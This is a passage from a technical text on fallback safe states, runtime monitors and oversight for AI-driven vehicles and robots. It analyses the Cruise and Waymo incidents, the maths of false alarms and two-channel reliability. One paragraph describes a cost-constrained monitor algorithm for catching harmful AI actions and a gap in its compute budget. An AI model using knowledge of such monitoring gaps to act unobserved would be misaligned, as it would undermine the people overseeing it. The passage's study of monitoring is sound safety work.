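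If C and Z add up to 0.3 metres, a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3 must stay about 1.2 metres from a person. More than half of that is the distance the person walks before the robot stops. At a quarter of the speed, the distance shrinks to about 0.6 metres. If people spend a fifth of the shift close enough to force the robot down to quarter speed, it loses 15 per cent of its output. Such installations commonly use safety-certified laser scanners, which detect any object and don't need to recognise it as a person. If a learned detector in the same role missed somebody, the robot could stay at full speed next to them.

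A slow vehicle in traffic is an obstacle for everyone behind it. If a car drops to 40 km/h on a motorway where others travel at 100 km/h, a driver who notices it 100 metres ahead has six seconds to react, or 3.6 seconds if the car has stopped in its lane. Slowing is better than stopping, but leaving at the next exit is better than either. Unexpected braking is a hazard even when a person is driving. Transport Canada lists a recall of 2023 Ford Escapes whose misaligned radar can detect an obstacle that does not exist and make the car slow or stop suddenly.

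### Safe states that have to last

A safe state also has to stay safe until help arrives, and some do not. Switching off an insulin pump prevents an overdose in the next hour, but a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin overnight can become dangerously ill. After fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, dozens of robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, got stuck in heavy traffic. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in the incident registry The Machine Record.

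The right fallback for a system can change within days, even if the system itself does not. In safe mode, which is designed for a long wait, a space probe typically turns its solar panels towards the Sun, shuts down its science instruments and waits for commands from Earth. NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it passed Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. It resumed normal operations three days later. The same response during the flyby would have made the mission miss its only close look at Pluto, so engineers had programmed the probe to recover by itself and carry on with its schedule during that period.

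For a clinical model, the safe state is usually to withdraw its output and return to usual care. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a commercial sepsis alert that was raising false alarms because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients. Doctors and nurses still knew how to look for sepsis without it. But a hospital's capacity to provide usual care can shrink once it relies on software. If a model has taken over 40 per cent of a department's chest X-rays, withdrawing it immediately increases the radiologists' workload by two thirds. The hospital therefore has to keep enough radiologists available, or accept a slower service as a degraded mode and decide in advance which patients come first.

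### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The car industry calls the end point of a vehicle's fallback a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) explains that this name is misleading. The industry's standard, SAE J3016, describes only a stable, stopped condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash, so the remaining risk need not be minimal. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car made a bad accident worse by trying to reach this condition.

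The pedestrian was crossing a street against the signal and had paused in the lane next to a driverless Cruise car. The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed what followed from the car's own data. Times are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | A human-driven Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 6.5 metres ahead of it |
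| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h and then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | Her body resists the movement, and the traction control intervenes |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers a degraded state |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

The software detected the collision, and its response depended partly on what the car had hit and partly on where the impact was. It treated anything that was not a vehicle or another large object as a vulnerable person, so its failure to keep classifying her as a pedestrian made no difference to what it did next. But it got the location wrong. The collision detector inferred the point of impact from the tracks of objects just before it, and by then the lidar sensors could detect only a raised leg,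 bent towards the next lane. It recorded a side impact, which led to a pullover instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

The second and last error was in the car's map, which wrongly labelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, where a pullover was supposed to end, but the software concluded that it had not yet reached an acceptable place to stop. Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or actuator and no software fault in the narrow sense, so the car's health monitor had no fault to report before the crash.

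A much simpler monitor, based on wheel speed, limited the harm. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The wheel-speed sensors registered that one wheel was not turning like the others, which ended a manoeuvre that could have continued for up to 30 metres. Exponent calls the stop immediate, but Koopman points out that this degraded state prescribes slowing down gradually, and the car took three seconds. Its designers had planned that response for a mechanical fault. Braking as hard as it had after the impact would have stopped the car in about 0.8 seconds, even from 12 km/h, the top speed it reached while dragging her.

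Exponent also states that the car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, which show that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, from 6.5 metres away, would have avoided contact. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it would hit her, so it could have spent a second recognising the danger and still stopped well short. The car did not predict that either the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter its lane, and it later sped up slightly. Slowing down for any collision in the next lane would have been a precaution with little downside.

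Koopman argues that after a detected collision, a car should not move until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including under the car, and that a brief wait for remote assistance is justified even if it blocks traffic. He suspects that public criticism of earlier stranded robotaxis encouraged Cruise to clear the lane quickly. That motive is speculation, although Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the manoeuvre as minimising both safety risks and "other disruption". The timing supports his recommendation, because remote staff had connected within five seconds of the impact, while the car was still moving. According to interview notes, one of them saw the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet, but the investigators could not interview that person to confirm it.

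Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed the collision detector. It reported that the car would have remained stationary with the update. The supervised test fleet received the update first. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation in January 2025, so there is no public record of how the remedy performed in driverless service. Correcting the response to one known crash is also easier than showing that the detector will correctly locate a person in a future crash.

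### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city. The perception systems in Waymo's cars largely worked. According to the company's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm its choice before it proceeds. The outage produced so many requests at once that they backed up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

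The Voice of San Francisco puts the number of stoppages at almost 1,600. Dividing that by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because the two counts come from different sources and some stoppages may not have been at dark signals. But stopping was clearly not rare. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city leaders later complained of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars.

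Such a fallback can collapse when requests arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 10 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. If an outage raises the rate to 60, the backlog grows by 20 cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will stand in the road for seven and a half minutes. A small outage might never reveal the problem, because requests may stay within capacity. Waymo reports that its protocol had worked in smaller outages.

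Other effects made the jam worse. Some stopped robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) observed that clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car as independent. The outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection cannot ask remote staff for help. Emergency crews could not always reach Waymo either. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), the company told a city hearing in March 2026 that the same surge in requests had slowed answers on its hotline for first responders. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

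That description is fair, but it shouldn't excuse the design. Waiting and requesting help when uncertain was defensible for each car only while few other cars were doing the same. One robotaxi waiting at a junction delays some traffic, but hundreds can prevent a fire engine from reaching a fire. The harm from stopping therefore depends on how many vehicles stop for the same reason, which no car can determine from its own sensors.

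Waymo first paused its service and told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It later began sending the cars information about regional outages so they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights "more decisively", and it promised to revise its emergency procedures. The update reduces remote staff's workload by removing some human checks. That is reasonable if the checks rarely changed the car's decision, but Waymo's account does not include how often they did, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the company gave up.

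The results in 2026 are mixed. Before a storm on 18 November, Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction and another was disabled, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Far fewer cars were stranded than in December, but the events are too different to show how much of the improvement came from better preparation. A day earlier, California had ordered the company to stop driving on freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. In terms of the ladder, the state removed the cars' authority to drive on one type of road but still allowed them on others.

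### Choosing a safe state with perception that may be wrong

The two cases pull in opposite directions. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was, and many of the Waymo cars should have moved on. No single fallback would have been right for both, so the safe state has to depend on the situation. In principle, the software should choose the response a with the lowest expected harm:

expected harm of a = Σ P(s | evidence) H(a, s),

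where the sum runs over the possible situations s, such as "somebody is under the car" and "nobody is", and H(a, s) is the harm that response a would cause in each.

P(s | evidence) is hard to estimate because a system often needs a fallback when its perception has failed, and it then uses the same perception to choose the fallback. Cruise's software went wrong by adapting its response to the situation, whereas a simpler car that always stayed still after a collision would not have dragged anyone.

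Whether an adaptive fallback beats a fixed one depends on how often it misjudges the situation. Suppose that staying in the lane after a collision causes 1 unit of harm on average, for example from being hit from behind. Pulling over causes none if nobody is under the car and 100 units if somebody is. If there is a person underneath in 5 of every 100 collisions, always staying put causes 100 units. An adaptive car that overlooks a share e of those people causes

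5 × [100e + (1 − e)] units.

This is less than 100 only if e is below about 19 per cent. If dragging somebody counts as 1,000 units, the car may overlook at most 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show what a developer would have to measure. The relevant error rate is the one just after a crash, when people are in unusual positions and the sensors may be obstructed. Very little test data exists for those conditions.

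One solution is to base the fallback on a fact that is easy to establish. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping on motorways, requires the car to come to a standstill after any detectable collision. The car has to detect that it hit something, but not what it hit or where. The drawback is that it will sometimes stop in a live lane after a harmless scrape. On the night of the crash, Cruise's detector registered the collision and failed only to identify what the car had hit and where.

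Independent signals help for the same reason. Wheel speeds revealed a problem that the cameras' software had missed, and a power company's outage map does not depend on a car's view of a junction. A machine can also choose its fallback before it needs one, as in black-box Simplex, where the controller always keeps a checked plan in reserve. A shuttle entering fog could choose the next bay from its map while it could still see the kerb. A stored plan goes out of date as people and vehicles move, so it suits a loss of vision that lasts seconds better than one that lasts minutes.

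Remote staff can supply judgement that the car lacks. Despite the power cut, Koopman's advice to wait for them still holds for serious collisions, which are rare and mostly independent of one another, so a small team can respond to each within seconds. A power cut affects the whole fleet at once. Waiting for a person is therefore a sound fallback for isolated events, but a poor one for events that affect many machines together, unless the operator has staffed for that peak or the machines can clear the road without help. An earthquake would be the hardest test, since it could cause collisions, failed traffic signals and lost connections in the same minute.

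## False alarms, missed failures and the reliability of the combined system

Each false alarm triggers an unnecessary fallback, and a monitor has many chances to raise one. At 10 decisions a second, it makes 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 produces 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the shuttle stops for 30 seconds each time, it loses about 3 per cent of its operating time.

Published error rates can look better than they are because readers rarely convert errors per decision into errors per hour. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) describes a false-alarm rate below 5 in 1,000 as "negligibly low". If that rate applied to each decision, a system making 10 decisions a second could raise up to 180 false alarms an hour. *Thread Homeostasis* (2019), which deals with software that makes thousands of system calls a second, warns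 that users who see too many false alarms learn to ignore real ones too.

### Waiting for three alarms in a row

A common remedy is to react only to three alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that three particular decisions are all false alarms is 0.0001³, or one in a trillion. The shuttle would then stop needlessly about once in 28 million hours. The rule adds 0.2 seconds of delay, because the monitor must wait for two more decisions.

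In practice, successive frames are correlated. Low sun on a wet lens lasts for many frames, so one false alarm makes the next more likely. Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 still triggers a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 3.6 false alarms an hour then arrive in 0.36 bursts an hour, averaging 10 alarms each. Since 81 per cent of the bursts (0.9²) last at least three frames, the rule prevents only about a fifth of the stops, and the shuttle still stops needlessly 0.29 times an hour.

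Requiring three alarms in a row also makes detection worse. A failure that lasts only two frames cannot trigger the fallback. If a failure persists but the monitor recognises only half of the bad frames, at random, three alarms in a row take an average of 14 frames, while a single alarm takes 2. The 12 extra frames last 1.2 seconds, which adds 12 metres to the stopping distance at 10 metres per second.

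A less rigid method adds up the monitor's scores over a short window. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested this on robots with learned controllers. When the monitor used only the current time step, it flagged most successful runs as failures. Adding up recent scores greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed detection only slightly.

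### Why rare failures make most alarms false

Let π be the probability of a dangerous failure at a given decision, r the share of failures the monitor catches, and f its false-alarm rate. By Bayes' rule, the share of alarms that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Suppose a component fails once in a million decisions, and its monitor catches 99 per cent of failures but raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 correct decisions. Only about 1 in 100 alarms will then indicate a real failure. Catching every failure would hardly change this proportion, but reducing the false-alarm rate to one in a million would raise it to about half.

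On a test set in which half of the cases are failures, 99.99 per cent of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Developers often need such test sets to collect enough failures, but the share of correct alarms they measure there does not apply in service.

### Choosing the best threshold

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, derive it for collision warnings, and the same reasoning works for a fallback. Let p be the probability of a failure given everything the monitor has observed. Let C_M be the cost of a missed failure and C_F the cost of a needless fallback. Continuing costs pC_M on average, and falling back costs (1 − p)C_F. The machine should therefore fall back when

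p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If a missed failure is 10 times as bad as a needless fallback, the system should fall back when the probability of failure exceeds 9 per cent, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1 per cent. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, where a needless intervention disrupts a mission, with a lift whose doors must not close on anyone. The lift's designers can accept more false alarms because passengers can almost always take the stairs.

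Many monitors produce a score instead of a probability. Engineers can convert it into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that score is during failures than during normal operation. The condition then becomes

likelihood ratio > (C_F / C_M) × (1 − π)/π.

For example, suppose a missed failure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless fallback. The monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in normal operation and on 4 during failures. The best threshold then depends on how common failures are:

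| Conditions | Probability of failure | Best threshold | False-alarm rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.73 | 1 in 10,000 | 61% |
| Fog | 1 in 10,000 | 2.58 | 1 in 200 | 92% |

In clear weather, fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is correct even at the best threshold, so a large share of false alarms does not prove that engineers have set the threshold badly. In fog, the best threshold would produce 180 false alarms an hour at 10 decisions a second, so it would be more sensible to drive slowly until the fog clears.

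The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of p. Motro and colleagues recommend simulating many possible movements of the vehicles and counting the collisions. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, a borderline case averages one collision in 1,000 simulations, so chance largely determines whether the alarm sounds. Motro and colleagues show that an error of ε in the estimate adds at most ε(C_F + C_M) to the expected cost, so the monitor needs more simulations when a missed collision would be more serious.

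### Accurate alarms that are not worth acting on

A monitor can distinguish failures from successes well and still do more harm than good. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated robot arms. Two learned models turned camera images and written instructions into movements. The researchers saved the state of the simulation at many points and ran 128,340 replays from those points with different responses.

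In the main test, an alarm made the robot abandon its attempt and start again. Each reset cost 1 unit, and the time for a typical successful attempt cost 0.1 units. Acting on the alarms is worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate is below

f* = π/(1 − π) × (average time cost saved per failure) / (cost of a needless reset),

where π is now the share of attempts that fail.

With one of the models, 13.7 per cent of attempts failed. A monitor that raised an alarm when the arm stopped making progress caught 88 per cent of the failures, but on average not until step 133 of 220, so it saved only about 0.08 units per failure. Each needless reset used about 1.24 units, including the new attempt. The break-even false-alarm rate was therefore 1 per cent, but the monitor's actual rate was 7.25 per cent, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the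 first step would have broken even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0 to 3.3 per cent, depending on the model and the timing of the false alarms.

None of the monitors had a demonstrable benefit in the two main test conditions, although they passed 61 of 75 comparisons on standard measures of detection and timing. Some of those measures overstated the monitors' performance because every failed attempt ran until the time limit. Counting the steps would therefore have separated the failures from the successes perfectly, but too late to help.

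Safety monitors could still be useful in other settings. A missed failure in this experiment only wasted time, but preventing one that could injure somebody would justify many more false alarms. Frequent failures also raise the break-even rate. When the researchers weakened one model so that 34 per cent of its attempts failed, a monitor did reduce the total cost in some tests.

### Combining monitors

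A system with several monitors can fall back when any of them raises an alarm, when all of them do, or when a majority do. Suppose each monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and misses 10 per cent of failures, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1% | 10% |
| Any of two | 2% | 1% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 19% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |

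Majority voting reduces both false alarms and missed failures. *Automatic Generation of RAMS Analyses from Model-based Functional Descriptions* (2020) gives the example of three infrared fire detectors, where the system misses a fire or raises a false alarm only if at least two detectors are wrong. But if three monitors use one camera, the same glare can trigger all of them, and voting won't prevent the false alarm.

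The false-alarm rate of the "any" rule is at most the sum of the monitors' separate rates, even when their false alarms are correlated. Designers who can accept a total rate of 1 per cent can therefore allow four monitors 0.25 per cent each. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) adapts related statistical methods to combine several OOD scores while keeping false alarms below a set limit.

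Römer and colleagues compared "any" and "both" on five robot tasks, two of them with real robots. One of their monitors looks for unfamiliar camera images and the other for uncertainty in the movements the model proposes. In the table, false alarms are the share of successful runs that the monitors flagged. Detection time is a share of the maximum task length. The high threshold was constant, while the low one varied during the task:

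| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | High | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both | Low | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Any | High | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Any | Low | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The two middle rows give the fairest comparison because their detection rates are similar. In these rows, the "both" rule caused far fewer false alarms but took longer to detect a failure. Engineers therefore have to choose the rule and the thresholds together. Römer and colleagues suggest using "any" where a failure could endanger people.

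Requiring agreement works only if the same failure tends to trigger both monitors. The results in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* imply that, in the runway experiment, the OOD check and the feature monitor agreed on only about 5 per cent of the detector's errors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses one detector for erratic movements and another for a robot that moves steadily without making progress. A failure of one kind may never trigger the other detector, so the natural rule is to raise an alarm when either one triggers, even though this can increase false alarms.

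Running every monitor on every decision can also take too much computation. *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* presents an algorithm that chooses which monitors to run and when, then intervenes in the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. It caught more than twice the share of harmful AI actions that a simple baseline did. However, its budget limits only the average across decisions, so a single decision can exceed it. A vehicle that runs a 1-millisecond check on every frame and a 50-millisecond check on one frame in 50 averages 2 milliseconds per frame, but it needs 51 milliseconds when both checks run, and that may be a frame where the delay is dangerous.

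Sensing also uses resources. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) trains a policy to choose what the monitor observes. With a high penalty on sensing, the policy used about 73 per cent fewer resources than random choice and still performed better than the baseline. *Monitizer* (2024), an open-source tool, tunes and compares 19 monitors for neural networks according to an objective the user sets.

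### A reliability bound for two channels

Engineers also need to know how reliable the component and its safeguard are together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, studied this question, which arose at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. The station's main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, which nobody could plausibly claim is fault-free. The station also has a much simpler, hard-wired protection system, and either system can shut the reactor down.

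Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails when the plant needs it. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect, meaning that it contains a fault that could ever make it fail in this role. The bound is

probability that the system fails on demand ≤ p_A × p_B.

The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does. They can still multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect, because B's imperfection is a permanent property of its design, and knowing that A has failed on a particular demand does not make a fault in that design more likely. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the system's probability of failure is at most 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

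Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels is likely to underestimate how often both fail, because the same situations are often difficult for both. Suppose 1 per cent of demands occur in fog, and two pedestrian detectors each fail on 10 per cent of those demands and on no others. Each detector then has a failure probability of 10⁻³. Even if their errors in fog are independent, the probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplication.

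The bound assumes that B can bring the machine to a safe state without A's help, and that B is simple enough for a claim of perfection to be credible. The second assumption excludes most learned monitors. Once a monitor has missed one relevant failure in testing, engineers know it is imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is just p_A. The monitor may still prevent many accidents, but engineers would have to justify its benefit in another way. A rule that compares stopping distance with measured free distance is a better candidate for B.

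The estimate of p_A must also come from tests in which each situation occurs as often as it does in service. If the AI component drifts, an old estimate of p_A is too low. Finally, the two channels must not share a cause of failure.

### Shared causes and unsuitable rules

Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for causes common to both channels, which makes the bound approximately

C + p_A × p_B.

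They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a plausible and conservative value for C. With the earlier figures, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ would bring their product down to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be slightly above 10⁻⁵. Beyond a certain point, separating the channels better is therefore more useful than improving each one.

Faults in shared sensors can cause most of the combined system's failures. Suppose an AI component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and its monitor has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect. If faults in a shared camera disable both once in 10,000 hours, the total failure rate is up to 11 in 100,000 hours, and camera faults account for 10 of the 11. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that redundant parts may also share software, communication, calibration or power. Learned components can share training data too, so two networks trained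 on data without wheelchairs may both overlook a wheelchair user.

A monitor can also work as designed but apply the wrong rule. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor was set to treat any roll rate that high as implausible and as a sign that a data connection had failed. It triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays during the recovery.

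Efforts to suppress false alarms can cause real failures to be missed. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both fuel-control computers had failed. One of the computers still counted as healthy even though its commands no longer reached the pumps. The investigators recommended letting the independent device always trigger the warning. Littlewood and Rushby suspect the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

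### When the monitor itself deteriorates

Drift can affect a monitor as well as the component it guards. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the clear-weather threshold is 3.73. If an ageing lens raises all the scores by 0.5, the false-alarm rate increases about sixfold, to around 22 an hour, which the operator will soon notice.

A fall of 0.5 is more dangerous because an operator who tracks only the number of alarms could mistake it for an improvement. False alarms drop to fewer than one every two hours, but the share of failures caught also falls, from 61 to 41 per cent. Replaying recordings of known failures through the monitor would reveal this loss, provided that the test includes the current camera and lens.

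A threshold can be wrong from the start if the calibration data do not represent later use. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set their thresholds for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, but one type of monitor averaged 26.5 per cent on new attempts. Römer and colleagues calibrated their high threshold for a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent, yet the "both" rule flagged 13 per cent of successful runs. Their guarantee covers only runs similar to those used for calibration, and the tests included unfamiliar situations that the robots handled successfully.

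A monitor may also stop working without anyone noticing, because a failed monitor looks the same as one that has detected no problem. If such faults occur λ times per hour and engineers test the monitor every T hours, the monitor is out of action about λT/2 of the time. With one fault per 100,000 hours and a test every 1,000 hours, that is 0.5 per cent. Testing every 10 hours reduces it to 0.005 per cent.

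The monitor's computing load can slow the component. If a detector needs 80 of the 100 milliseconds available for each decision, running a 30-millisecond monitor on the same processor makes the detector miss every deadline. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020) warns that this overhead may be considerable. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reduces it by reusing calculations the robot's model has already made and checking only some of the intermediate steps. Running the monitor on a separate processor avoids the slowdown and removes a shared cause of failure, but it costs more and uses more power.

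### How many hours without a failure?

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its system fails dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence, that probability must be no more than 5 per cent when λ is 10⁻⁵ per hour. The required time is

T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁵ ≈ 300,000 hours.

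Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, assuming a constant failure rate. One machine would need 34 years of continuous operation, and a fleet of 100 shuttles running 10 hours a day would need 300 days. Testing for 100,000 hours without a failure would give only 63 per cent confidence. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours.

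The assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful for an AI component, given how much the pedestrian detector's success rate in *CUBICS* varied between conditions. If only 1 per cent of the 300,000 test hours were foggy, 3,000 hours of fog without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 hours of fog. Under a strict interpretation, every update to the model also restarts the count of test hours.

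The two-channel bound can shorten the test considerably. Showing that the AI component fails no more than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 failure-free hours. If analysis and formal proof support a 1 per cent probability that the monitor is imperfect, the combined claim is again one failure in 100,000 hours. However, confidence in the combined claim is lower than confidence in either part. Littlewood and Rushby cite the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If engineers are 95 per cent confident in the AI component's failure rate and 90 per cent confident in the figure for the monitor, they can be 85 per cent confident in the combined claim, before allowing for shared causes.

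Engineers cannot use this shortcut with a learned monitor and have to measure what fraction of failures it catches. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 99 per cent, they need about 300 failures without a miss. If the component fails once in 1,000 hours, waiting for that many failures would again take about 300,000 hours. They can produce failures deliberately, but the result then depends on how closely these resemble the failures that occur in service.

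### Needless fallbacks are hazards too

One objection to strict monitoring is that it replaces one danger with another. Suppose false alarms stop the shuttle in the road once in 100 hours, and one such stop in 1,000 leads to a crash. These stops alone would cause one crash in 100,000 hours, which equals the whole allowance in the claim above. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* similarly warns that unnecessary interventions can destabilise a system that would otherwise have stayed safe.

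The usual remedy is to start with a milder response. Suppose the shuttle slows down at the first alarm and stops only if the alarm persists, as one false alarm in 10 does. If one slowdown in 100,000 leads to a crash, needless fallbacks would now cause about 1.1 crashes per million hours, roughly a ninth as many as before.

The threshold calculation supports this approach. Suppose a missed failure causes a loss of 1,000 units and a needless stop causes a loss of 1 unit. If stopping is the only response available, the shuttle should stop when the probability of failure exceeds 0.1 per cent. Suppose it can also slow down, which causes a loss of 0.01 units and prevents half of the harm from a failure. It should then slow down when the probability exceeds 0.002 per cent and stop when it reaches 0.2 per cent. Having the slowdown available lets the shuttle respond to weaker evidence and still stop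 less often. When the evidence is strong from the start, the shuttle should stop at once, since slowing down first would waste braking distance.

The robot experiments give this reply some support. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the full reset with a short recovery manoeuvre, in which the arm paused, sometimes lowered and released its object, pulled back and then continued. This reduced the extra penalty for acting on the alarms by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Even with this manoeuvre, however, no monitor was demonstrably better than never intervening in the main test conditions.

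The milder response did not always help. For one model, the manoeuvre increased the number of failed attempts that the robot could still have rescued at some point from 14 to 33 out of 66, compared with continuing. For a weakened version of that model, it reduced the number from 50 to 43 out of 51. Engineers therefore have to test each response with the component it is meant to help.

A system can also regain availability by returning control to the primary sooner. Slagel and colleagues applied their verified framework to two drones flying towards each other. The backup moves one drone sideways, and the primary resumes once the drones have passed each other. Their rule for regaining control guarantees that the system can return to a state in which the primary may take over, but not that it always will.

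## Oversight by operators and regulators

After a monitor stops the shuttle, people have to decide whether it may drive again and whether the rest of the fleet, which uses the same detector, may keep driving in the meantime. These decisions take minutes or weeks rather than milliseconds, and the law assigns some of them to particular people.

### From an alarm to a restart

When the shuttle parks in a bay because its fog monitor has rejected the detector, a remote operator receives the alarm, looks through the cameras, speaks to the passengers and keeps the vehicle parked if anything seems wrong. The operator should not be able to change the visibility limit that triggered the alarm, because waiting passengers create pressure to relax it. A safety engineer on duty receives the same alarm, along with any from the slow monitors, and looks for a pattern across the fleet.

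The engineer needs the authority to restrict every shuttle at once, for example by banning operation in fog, without asking a manager. Lifting the restriction should be harder, because a premature restart can injure someone, while a needless restriction only reduces availability. A sensible rule requires signatures from both the engineer who investigated the cause and someone who is not responsible for the service's income. EU machinery law applies the same principle to emergency stops by requiring that releasing the button only permits a restart and does not cause one.

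A delay in responding to an alarm can be as dangerous as a delay in raising it. Suppose a fleet of 100 shuttles runs 10 hours a day, or 1,000 hours in total, and drift adds one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours. A committee that meets once a month takes 15 days on average to respond, which allows 1.5 extra failures. The operator can limit this delay by setting a deadline and a default action, such as automatically restricting the fleet if nobody has reviewed the alarm within 24 hours.

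The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. It divides duties between the provider, which develops or sells the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that the provider must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system. An authority that finds a violation may allow at most 15 working days for this. The shuttle fleet would have about two extra failures in that time, so the operator should not wait for the authority to act.

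Investigators need a log to find the cause of an incident. It should record the versions of the model and the surrounding software, the monitor's score and threshold, the machine's response, and who confirmed or overrode it, all with exact times. The AI Act requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. That is long enough to investigate a single crash but too short to compare errors from one winter to the next, so an operator that wants to detect seasonal drift should keep at least a sample of its logs for longer.

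The new UN rules for automated driving concentrate on the moments around an event. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they require a framework for monitoring and reporting after deployment. An amendment that GlobalAutoRegs summarises requires image recording from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If the impact had been treated as the event in the Cruise crash, such a recording would have included the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian but ended 1.8 seconds before the Cruise car finally stopped.

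### Approving a retrained model or restoring the old one

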